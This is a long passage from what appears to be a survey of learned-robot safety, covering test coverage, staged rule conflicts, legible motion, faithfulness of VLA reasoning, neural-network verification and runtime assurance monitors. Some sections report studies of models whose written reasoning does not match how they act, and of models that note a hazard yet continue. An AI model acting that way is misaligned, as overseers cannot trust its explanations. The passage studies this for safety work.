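In 82 of the 100 aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision. They state that either none was possible from that starting position or the search had missed it. An unsuccessful search doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, as a random sample with no failures would. It also proves nothing about conditions it did not try, unlike the formal proofs discussed later. Testers can learn more from an unsuccessful search by planting known faults in a copy of the system. If the search misses those, then finding no failures in the real system is little evidence that it is safe.

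Coverage measures are meant to show when testers have searched enough. One measure, dispersion, is the size of the largest gap between tested conditions. Dispersion is hard to calculate exactly when many conditions vary, so testers often estimate it on a grid, and the result depends on how fine the grid is. A grid with ten values each for walking speed and starting time has 100 points, but a grid with ten values for each of ten quantities has 10 billion.

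Testers can instead measure coverage, the share of the system's states that their runs have reached. Many states may be unreachable, which keeps coverage low however long the search continues. Corso and colleagues describe a rule that ends the search when new runs stop adding much coverage, but coverage can also level off because the search method is stuck.

Neither measure includes conditions that the testers never thought to vary. Testers of Uber's car could have tried every walking speed and starting time for pedestrians at crosswalks and reported full coverage, without including anyone who crossed elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did.

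### Building a test around a conflict

A test of how a robot handles conflicting constraints needs unavoidable failures, which most searches treat as a nuisance. Testers can create one by starting with a situation in which the robot can meet every constraint, then tightening it until the robot can't. In the corridor, with the shelf at 3 metres and both clearances at half a metre, a dummy on a motorised trolley can take the person's place. The robot has just enough room if the trolley stops at 1.9 metres, but if the trolley goes on to 2.2 metres, only 0.8 metres remain and no position satisfies both rules.

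The testers should confirm that the robot cannot satisfy every rule, since a situation may be difficult without being a true conflict. In simple cases they can calculate this, for example with the feasibility reserve that Sah and Keshavan developed for robot teams. In complicated cases they can fix the dummy's movements and have an optimiser search for robot actions that satisfy every rule. If it finds some, the case belongs in an ordinary safety test.

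A pass-or-fail score can't distinguish between robots in a true conflict because every robot fails. Testers have to write down beforehand which constraint should give way and by how much, then record the robot's margin on each constraint. With the dummy at 2.2 metres, a robot that correctly puts people first keeps 0.5 metres from the dummy and 0.3 metres from the shelf. One that treats the rules equally keeps 0.4 metres from both, and one that puts the shelf first comes within 0.3 metres of the dummy.

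The test should also vary what is at stake, for example by replacing cardboard boxes on the shelf with glass bottles, to check whether the robot's choice changes as its designers intended. If the robot makes no wrong choices in about 300 staged conflicts, testers can be 95% confident that it would choose wrongly in at most 1% of conflicts drawn from the same mixture.

Some episodes should begin before the robot enters the corridor, because the best decision may be to wait outside until the person has passed. Testers should report these results separately from those of episodes that begin inside the corridor. Otherwise, a robot that nearly always waits could have a high average score even if it protects the shelf at the person's expense whenever it gets caught between them.

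## Can people tell what a robot will do, and why?

Engineers can learn how a robot handles a conflict between its constraints by staging one, but a person who meets the robot in a corridor won't have seen their results. She has to judge what it will do from its motion and from any lights, text or speech that announce its plans. Some robot models also write out their reasoning before they act, which may help people understand why the robot chose an action. Engineers can also look for the reasons inside the neural network. These sources can disagree. The reason a robot gives may be false even when its motion is clear, or it may be true but impossible to guess from the motion.

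### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) showed in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that legible motion, which reveals the goal early, is not always predictable to someone who knows the goal. A robot that reaches straight for one of two cups standing close together moves predictably, but for most of the way an observer can't tell which cup it is reaching for.

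Their model assumes that an observer expects the robot to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path. The observer then asks how efficient the path so far would be as a way of reaching each possible goal. Suppose the hand started at *S* and is now at *Q*. In a longer account of the work, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the probability of a goal *G* as

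P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(−*C* − *V*_G(*Q*)) / exp(−*V*_G(*S*)).

Here P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, *C* is the cost of the path so far, *V*_G(*Q*) is the lowest possible cost of finishing from *Q*, and *V*_G(*S*) is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip. The probabilities of all the goals add up to 1, so *C*, which is the same for every goal, cancels out. If cost means length, the observer compares how much closer the hand has come to each object.

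The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives the true goal *G*\*, with early moments weighted more:

legibility = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The weight *f*(*t*) can be *T* − *t*, the time remaining in a movement of duration *T*. The predictability score is exp(−cost of the whole path), so it falls as the path gets longer.

Suppose two cups stand 50 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, one 10 centimetres left of centre and the other 10 centimetres right. The robot's target is the right-hand cup. The hand can move straight to that cup, or swing out through a point 25 centimetres ahead and 20 to the right, spending half the time on each part. We set a penalty of 1 for every 5 centimetres travelled and assume that each cup is equally likely to be the target at the start.

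| Time elapsed | Weight | Probability of the right-hand cup, straight path | Probability, exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| One quarter | 3 | 56% | 73% |
| Half | 2 | 68% | 92% |
| Three quarters | 1 | 85% | 95% |
| Legibility score | | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The exaggerated path is clearer, but it is 59 centimetres long instead of 51, which cuts its predictability score to about a fifth of the straight path's.

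Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct answer scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. Other viewers rated how well each motion matched what they had imagined, and gave the predictable paths 0.8 points more on a seven-point scale. Both effect sizes were small.

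For HERB, people expected the straight reach no more than the exaggerated one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, each had a different idea. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. Designers can calculate a legible path only if they know what the observer considers normal, and observers may disagree about that.

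Exaggeration also stops helping beyond a certain point. In another experiment with the moving dot, legibility rose as the researchers allowed larger detours, then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, viewers were less confident after seeing the largest detour than a moderate one, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

### Learned policies and people on the move

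Developers can now add legibility to learned policies. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) trained a small additional network that exaggerates a robot's path only when another object is close enough to cause confusion. In ambiguous reaching tasks, the network raised a score for keeping away from the wrong object from 0.52 to 0.70 and lowered efficiency from 0.67 to 0.43. When the goal was obvious, it raised efficiency from 0.65 to 0.80. The method also worked on a real robot arm, but the researchers measured distances and did not ask people to guess the goal, so nobody has shown that it helps observers.

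*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) scores a robot's actions one at a time, because planning a whole path in advance doesn't suit a robot that shares control with a person. Each score compares how likely the action would be under the intended goal and under the goal most easily confused with it.

The same mathematics can make a robot's intent harder to infer. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a policy with a setting that ranges from −1 (ambiguous motion) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (legible). Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) extended the original method to deceptive motion.

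All these methods assume that the robot sticks to one goal. In *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a student describes a simulated household robot that replanned at every step and sometimes changed course halfway through a doorway. When the robot committed to 50 actions at a time, its success on navigation tasks rose from about 30% to 100%. Its actions over the next two seconds also became easier to predict, but it did not react to anything new during that time.

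In a hallway, a robot's destination is usually obvious but the side on which it will pass someone is not, so the passing side may be more useful to signal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes a study in which 45 people repeatedly passed an oncoming robot in a hallway. They walked more smoothly and found the encounter less demanding when the robot signalled its passing side, particularly if it adapted that choice as they moved.

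A second study, also with 45 people, found that legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently show this benefit. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the costs in the observer model by a larger number. In the cup example, dividing the lengths by 20 centimetres instead of 5 lowers the probability halfway along the exaggerated path from 92% to 65%.

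Speech and text can be much clearer than motion. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short videos of the four-legged robot Spot and asked what it would do next. With no signal, about 14% of answers were correct, roughly what guessing among the six options would give. Accuracy rose to 44% with body movements such as leaning, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. Speech may work less well in a noisy street, and text may work less well when the sign faces the wrong way.

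Viewers were poor judges of their own understanding, so people may say they understand a robot and still be surprised by it. Their average confidence was about 4.7 out of 7 when the robot gave no signal and 4.2 when it signaled with body movements, even though the movements tripled their accuracy. Trust fell only slightly when signals contradicted each other, such as when a sign indicated a right turn while the body leaned left.

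### Does written reasoning drive the action?

In the Spot study, the researchers chose what the text said, but some robot models generate their own explanations. Before acting, such a model might write that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so it will slow down. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action. If a driving model's reasoning is faithful, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" should make the car turn right.

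Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, made this kind of change in four driving models. They kept the camera images the same and altered the written decision, for example by replacing a reason to stop with a statement that the road was clear. They also tried rewording the decision without changing its meaning, because any new text might disturb the planned path. If the altered decision shifts the path by 0.5 metres and the rewording shifts it by 0.3, the change in meaning accounts for 0.2 metres. In the actual tests, changes in meaning moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did.

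If replacing a car's reasoning text has little effect on its driving, the car is not necessarily less safe. When the cameras show a pedestrian and the replacement text is "the road is clear", the car should ignore the text. This also makes the test hard to interpret, because a model might use its reasoning when the reasoning agrees with the images and discount it when it doesn't.

Manalu and colleagues' other test avoids this difficulty. They erased the object that a model had named as important, along with its shadow and reflections, and had the model reason and plan again. They prepared such images for 425 cases across three of the models. From both tests, they conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving. One of the four models, ORION, passes its planner a separate numerical summary instead of the written words.

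Manalu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Song and colleagues that reached a similar view by training models with and without different kinds of information. Planning stayed strong without written reasoning but got worse without the background facts supplied as text. This shows that the models didn't need written reasoning to plan well, but it doesn't show whether a model that does write out its reasoning follows that reasoning.

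The evidence from robot arms is more mixed. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes an experiment that corrupted the reasoning of the model DeepThinkVLA on the LIBERO benchmark. Changing the names of objects affected the model's actions, but scrambling the order of steps or changing spatial terms had little effect. An operator could therefore learn something from the object the model names, but shouldn't rely on the model to follow the steps as written.

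Improving a model's driving does not necessarily improve its explanations. Foutter and colleagues tested the driving model Alpamayo on 200 scenes, with and without additional reinforcement learning. The additional training often brought the planned path closer to a human driver's even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) therefore scores a model's answers about cause and effect separately from its planned path when the scene changes. A language model gave the reasoning of UniDrive-VLA, one of the ten driving models tested, an average score of 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 2.

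Developers can train a model so that its stated reasoning better matches its actions. Foutter and colleagues built a second model that checks whether the reasoning fits the scene, whether each step follows from the last and whether the movement matches the reasoning. Rewarding a driving model for passing these checks improved its faithfulness by 4% over training that rewarded only agreement between reasoning and action, and by 18% over training that only reduced errors in the path. On artificial scenes with rare events, it was 1.6 times as responsive to changes as a leading model. But passing the checks does not prove that the reasoning caused the action because, as Foutter and colleagues point out, a model can write perfectly consistent reasoning and still compute its action in another way.

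Making the action depend on the text may also worsen performance. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that reasoning before acting can make stronger VLA models perform worse, and explores generating the reasoning after the action instead. Reasoning produced afterwards cannot have caused the decision, though it may still describe it accurately. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes that driving systems generally don't check during operation that their reasoning is reliable or matches the planned path.

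### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to identify which patterns of activity in a network correspond to which concepts, and whether those patterns influence the network's behaviour. Sinha and colleagues describe this work as still at an early stage for robots. One reason to pursue it is that a robot can do the right thing for the wrong internal reason, and people may be unable to tell this from its motion or its written explanation.

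In an early demonstration in 2025, Häon and colleagues found directions in the internal activity of OpenVLA and π0 that corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction of movement. By strengthening the activity along these directions while the model ran, they changed how the robot moved without retraining the model. They tested this in LIBERO and on a physical UR5 arm.

Intervening in this way gives stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the activity can affect the movement, though not that it controls the movement in every situation. To support a claim about the corridor, engineers would need to find the activity that represents the distance to a person, change it, and check that the robot slows down or speeds up as expected. They would need to repeat this in staged conflicts, where other influences on the robot's speed may become stronger.

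### When the corridor gets crowded

People who understand a robot on ordinary trips may find it hard to understand when its constraints conflict. The observer model assumes that people know what the robot usually tries to achieve, but they don't learn from ordinary trips which constraint it will give up. Robots that differ only in their penalty weights, for example, move almost identically until their constraints conflict.

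The robot also has less freedom to signal at that point. Goyal and colleagues' controller adds legibility to a weighted sum that includes safety and efficiency, so it trades legibility off against the other aims. In a corridor too narrow for sideways movement, the robot can signal only by changing speed, and the conflict already restricts its speed.

Legible motion, which makes a robot's goal easier to infer, can be less safe. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the robot showed which of two goals it was heading for by moving closer to an obstacle than people would expect. Truthfully announcing an action doesn't make it safe either, since a robot can announce that it is about to drive into someone. Similarly, language models can recognise a hazard in their written reasoning and still carry on with the task.

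The best argument for legibility is that it gives people time to prevent the conflict, which the robot cannot do alone once it is in the corridor. If the robot announces "stopping at the shelf" when the person is at 0.4 metres, she has one second to stop before the conflict begins.

But a safety claim based on this would be about both the robot and the people around it. Testers would have to measure how many people notice the signal, understand it and stop in time, including people who are distracted or can't hear. In the Spot study, about one answer in eight was wrong even with text. If a person might not respond, the robot still needs a safe fallback.

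Records also help investigators learn from a failure and prevent the next one. Because Uber's car had stored its data, the NTSB could trace how the software kept relabelling the woman in Tempe. In 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, to log its sensor data, actions and internal state.

For a robot with a learned policy, the recorder should keep the camera images, the instruction, the software version and any random numbers the policy used. It should also store the action the policy proposed and the action the safety filter sent to the motors. Engineers could then replay the decision and change one input at a time to find out what caused it. If the recorder kept only the robot's written explanation, they might correct a fault that did not cause the accident.

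## What can formal verification prove about a learned robot?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof can cover situations that nobody has tried, while tests cover only the situations that were run and a robot's explanation covers only the decision it accompanies.

Suppose a small neural network sets a robot's speed, and engineers want to know whether it ever commands more than 1.2 metres per second. If they try a million random inputs and find no violation, they can be 95% confident that at most about 3 in a million inputs drawn the same way would break the limit. A formal proof can show that no input in a specified set breaks it. The proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so it still holds when a rare situation becomes common, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the set.

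### A proof for a tiny network

A neural network consists of units that each add up weighted inputs and apply a function to the total. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Imagine a network with two inputs, the distance *d* to a wall in metres and the robot's current speed *v* in metres per second. Its output is the robot's next speed:

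output = ReLU(*d* − *v*) + ReLU(*v*).

The engineers want to prove that the output is at most 1.2 whenever *d* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *v* is between 0.4 and 0.6. In bound propagation, a verifier carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network, one layer at a time. Here *d* − *v* lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers and leave them unchanged, so the output lies between 0.7 and 1.3. That range extends past 1.2, so the proof fails.

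The property is still true. Both ReLUs pass their inputs on, so *v* cancels out and the output equals *d*, which is at most 1.1. The calculation did not account for the cancellation because it treated the two terms separately. A total of 1.3 would require *v* to be 0.4 in one term and 0.6 in the other.

Splitting the range of *v* in half reduces this error:

| Range of *v* | Range of *d* − *v* | Bounds on the output |
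|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Neither half allows an output above 1.2, and together they cover every permitted input, so the proof is complete. Proving a tighter limit this way takes more pieces, and "at most 1.11" would take 20 pieces. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million pieces.

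Better verifiers carry both formulas and numbers through the network. Such a tool would simplify (*d* − *v*) + *v* to *d* and finish without splitting. If the engineers had asked it to prove an upper bound of 1.05, it could have returned a counterexample, such as *d* = 1.1 and *v* = 0.5.

### From collision avoidance to today's verifiers

A verifier can also split the problem into cases by unit, because each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. A network with *n* ReLUs then has up to 2^*n* cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

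Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, which extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent for a while, fixes the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the fixes don't suffice. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 10^90 possible combinations of cases. They proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

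These proofs are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and others never finished. The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found a counterexample in the other 47.

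The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on four kinds of network. A tool solves a problem by producing either a proof or a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | What may vary | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 measurements of the two aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel value to all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 numbers that control the image | 20 of 21 |
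| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | every pixel value, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

The winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of those problems involve text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, so the total makes verification look easier than it is for larger networks.

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of parameters. A proof is easier when few inputs vary, or when the inputs vary so little that hardly any ReLU can switch between its two cases. The network's design also matters. Transformers, the design behind language models and most VLA models, contain more kinds of nonlinear calculation than older networks. The transformer problems use networks shrunk to two or three layers, which classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

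Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This may be a real advance, but the result can't confirm it because the problem set excluded cases with known counterexamples. A faulty tool that declared every network safe would also score 200. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers to other problems as incorrect.

OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG16 and about 90,000 times as many as the larger of the two small vision transformers in the table. A proof about a VLA model would also have to cover its written instructions and, in many models, the random numbers it uses to generate movements.

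Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the verdict when an output is very close to a limit. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that other software can check.

### A correct proof and a crash

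The tiny network stays within its speed limit but still drives the robot into the wall. Suppose the robot starts 1 metre from the wall at 0.5 metres per second and holds each new speed for half a second. The network first outputs 1.0. Half a second later, the robot is 0.5 metres from the wall and moving at 1.0 metres per second. Now *d* − *v* is negative, so the first ReLU outputs zero, the second outputs 1.0, and the robot keeps its speed. It hits the wall half a second later.

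Every starting point that the proof covered leads to the same crash, and the speed never exceeds 1.1. The proof was correct, but it covered only a single output and a small set of inputs, which the robot left after its first step.

Closed-loop reachability follows the network and the robot together. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's outputs for that set, and uses a model of the robot's motion to calculate where it could be next. It repeats this for each step and checks whether any reachable state is unsafe. If the verifier tracks distance and speed as separate ranges, the tiny network gives these results:

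| Time | True range of distances to the wall (m) | Calculated range (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 1 second | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The calculation correctly fails to prove the robot safe, but the calculated range widens at every step while the true range shrinks. Even if a better controller stopped the robot just short of the wall, the same method might be unable to rule out a crash. Long tasks therefore need tighter calculations, which take more computation.

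Engineers can avoid following every step by finding a set of safe states that the robot can never leave, which is also the idea behind control barrier functions. Some of the competition problems test this approach on control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem combines the controller, the description of the safe set and the model of motion in one network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six sets safe and finding counterexamples for the rest. A successful proof holds for as long as the modelled robot runs. But describing a kitchen robot's joints and the objects and people around it takes far more than six state variables.

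### Images have no simple formula

The tiny network takes a distance as its input, but most learned robots take camera images. To prove that such a robot slows down whenever a person is within 2 metres, engineers would need a formula for the set of all images of a person within that distance. Nobody can write that formula, because the set includes people in any clothes, posture and lighting.

Verifiers usually work with sets of inputs that are easy to describe, such as all images that differ from one photograph by at most 1/255 in each pixel value. When a person takes one step, many pixel values change by much more than that.

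In MetaRoom, one group of competition problems, the images vary as a camera moves through a detailed model of indoor scenes. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the camera may move only about a hundredth of a millimetre. In the robot tests described earlier, swinging the camera by tens of degrees made some models fail almost every time.

Researchers can also attach an image generator to the controller, as in another group of problems, where a network steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator produces the camera's view from the aircraft's position, heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof then has to cover only these four numbers, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. These proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover a wet taxiway at sunset if it never produces one.

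### "Do not harm people" is not a formula

A verifier also needs an exact statement of what must not happen. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that a rule against harming people requires formal definitions of both harm and causation. Researchers have proposed such definitions, but neither concept is easy to define in general, and people disagree about borderline cases.

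Engineers therefore use measurable substitutes, such as a minimum distance or a maximum force. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people want in every context. Handwritten rules for limited properties are at level 3. A robot constitution seems to fit level 2, a specification in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets.

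A robot can obey a substitute rule and still hurt someone, for instance by keeping half a metre away from everyone while blocking a fire exit. It may also need to break the rule to be useful, as a care robot does whenever it helps a patient stand. Most of the unsafe successes that Fan and colleagues found on LIBERO disappeared when they relaxed their limits, and a proof would be equally sensitive to where engineers set the limits.

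### When the model of the world is wrong

Every proof about a robot's motion relies on a model of that motion. If the model assumes a dry floor, the proof doesn't cover a wet one. The makers of one set of competition problems simplified the calculations by replacing a drone's physics with a small network trained to imitate it. Two tools solved all 80 problems, but their proofs cover only the network's imitation of the physics.

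Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If a proof covers *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, the robot meets the specification with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

Suppose a robot makes 10 decisions per second on a one-minute trip, or 600 steps. If the model is wrong once in 10,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of a safe trip is only about 94%. The true probability may be higher, since many model errors do no harm. A 99.99% guarantee would require a model that is wrong at most once in 6 million steps.

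Showing this from observation would take about 18 million steps without an error, by the earlier formula for failure-free records. That is 30,000 one-minute trips, the same number needed to test the robot directly. The proof therefore saves no testing if the evidence for the model comes only from watching ordinary trips.

Formal verification can reduce the testing needed later. When developers retrain a policy, they have to restart its count of clean episodes from zero, but their evidence about floors, brakes and walking speeds remains valid. They can rerun the proof with the new network and the old model of the robot and its surroundings. They would need new evidence only if the new policy takes the robot into situations where nobody has checked that model.

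People are the hardest part of a robot's environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, without predicting which one will occur. For example, the set might include walking in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. A larger set is less likely to omit what someone actually does, but it makes it harder to prove any robot safe.

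### What a proof can do about a conflict

Verification can show that a set of requirements is impossible to meet. Suppose the model allows the person in the corridor to come within 0.8 metres of the shelf while the robot is between them. The two clearances together need 1 metre, so no controller can satisfy both rules.

Every success in the kitchen task broke a safety rule. A proof could settle, for example, whether that task can be done within the rules at all, which tests cannot establish.

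People, not the verifier, have to decide which rule should give way. The robot in the corridor could give up clearance on either side, and the mathematics alone provides no reason to protect the person. Once people have written down a ranking, a verifier can check whether the robot follows it.

Engineers can also hide a conflict by accident. If they assume that the person always stops at least 1 metre from the shelf, the robot can follow both original rules and a proof may succeed. The robot will still face the conflict whenever someone keeps walking, but the proof doesn't cover that case, so anyone relying on it needs to read its assumptions as closely as its conclusion.

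### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such proofs to powerful AI systems in general. A "guaranteed safe" system would have a world model that describes its effects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the described effects against the specification. The guarantee can be absolute, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that improves with more computing power.

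Some researchers compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped bring the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade. They argue that tests alone cannot give similar assurance for AI, because relying on a test always means assuming that conditions in use will resemble those in the test.

One objection to formal verification is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, that would show that accurate models are possible. The point about explicit assumptions is convincing, but the argument from dangerous plans doesn't help with household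 robots, because a robot can scald someone without an accurate model of the world.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the position paper, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as its most substantial critics. In a comment on the post, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that researchers can build models that are both certain to include everything that could happen and narrow enough to be useful. The critic supports monitoring AI systems while they run, but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That last objection seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to check during operation whether the model still applies.

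A commenter on the post also asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. This is a serious problem for an AI system that might manipulate people through conversation. A model that allowed people to react in any way would certainly include how they actually react, but no useful chatbot could be proven safe under it. Verifying a slow delivery robot requires a much simpler model, perhaps only a limit on how fast people move. Even then, its designers may have to settle for a weaker claim, such as that the robot will have stopped before anyone walks into it.

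The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme, led by Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems. It hoped to offer numerical guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The clearest outcome so far is a change of direction. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part because it now expected many of the planned capabilities to arrive soon anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes a new focus on open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified products. The agency has also moved its applications work mainly towards cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

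ARIA attributed the change to faster progress in AI, so it does not show that the original plan was impossible. But it moves the work towards software, which already has an exact description, and away from the physical world, where the models are least certain. Some critics had considered software security the most promising part of the plan.

The verification competition offers some support for relying on AI agents. An AI coding assistant wrote most of Vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months, and the tool received no penalties for its answers. If AI systems write more verifiers, independent checks of their proofs will become more important.

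### Verifying the parts separately

Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) propose a less ambitious route for robots in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, an agenda published in June after a workshop. They argue that "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise, while individual pixels mean too little to write rules about. They suggest describing the scene in symbols at a level between these two, for example with a scene graph, which lists the objects and how they relate to one another. For the corridor, the graph might state that a person is 1.2 metres behind the robot and a shelf is 0.9 metres ahead.

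Engineers could then verify each part under stated assumptions about the others, which is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose the vision component guarantees that it reports every nearby person's distance to within 0.1 metres. If the planner keeps the reported distance above 0.6 metres, the real distance stays above 0.5 metres, and the proof about the planner involves only a few numbers rather than images.

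The vision component's guarantee would still have to come mostly from tests. If it misses a nearby person on one trip in 10,000, the planner's proof doesn't apply to that trip. Uber's software in Tempe kept changing its label for the woman crossing the road, so a proof about braking that assumed stable labels would not have applied. Zheng and colleagues therefore want the scene description to include uncertainty, so the planner can respond to a possible person as well as a confirmed one.

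Listing a proof's assumptions would also help engineers see what an update affects. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars predict other road users' intentions. If a proof about the planner had listed its assumptions about those predictions, engineers would have had a reason to check the school-bus rules again. Zheng and colleagues also want verification to examine how competing aims interact across components, because a robot can fail due to poor priorities even when each component works as intended.

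The article is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It also assumes that a robot has separate parts that pass a readable description between them. A VLA model that turns images directly into movements has no such description for a planner's proof to start from. Its developers would have to add one, then prove properties of a separate component that uses the description to limit the model's movements.

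## What do safety engineers rely on when the learned part cannot be proved?

Engineers can let an unproved policy run a robot if a simpler controller that they have checked can take over before the robot becomes unsafe. This approach, called runtime assurance, requires a proof for the simpler controller and the rule for switching to it, but not for the policy.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common design called Simplex. A monitor watches the robot's state and the policy's proposed action, and a switch sends the motors either that action or one from the backup controller. The safety filters described earlier adjust the proposed action instead of replacing it.

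### When the backup has to take over

A monitor that waits until the robot is about to break a rule will often act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The backup has to take over while a safe recovery is still possible.

Before each action, the monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the robot safe afterwards. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, and the previous check has shown that it can keep the robot safe from there. So if the robot starts in a state the backup can recover from, and the engineers' model of its motion is accurate, the backup can always keep it safe, whatever the policy proposes.

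This rule would have prevented the crash in which a small neural network drove the robot into a wall while obeying a proven speed limit. The robot starts 1 metre from the wall, and the network's first command takes it to 0.5 metres at a speed of 1 metre per second. Suppose the backup can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The robot then needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command. The next command would take the robot to the wall, so the monitor rejects it, and the backup stops the robot 0.25 metres short.

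That calculation takes only the proposed speed from the network, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

The backup also has to leave the robot in a state it can safely maintain. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to circle and a spacecraft has to enter a safe orbit. For complicated machines, engineers often can't work out all the recoverable states in advance, so the onboard computer simulates the recovery during operation. The further ahead it simulates, the less accurate the prediction.

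In the corridor, the robot has no safe recovery once it is inside and the person behind it keeps walking, so a sound monitor would have to stop it at the entrance. If the monitor also had to allow for anyone who might turn up later, the robot could never go in. The designers would have to either assume something about people, such as that they stop when a robot blocks their way, or accept that the backup can't always protect both distances.

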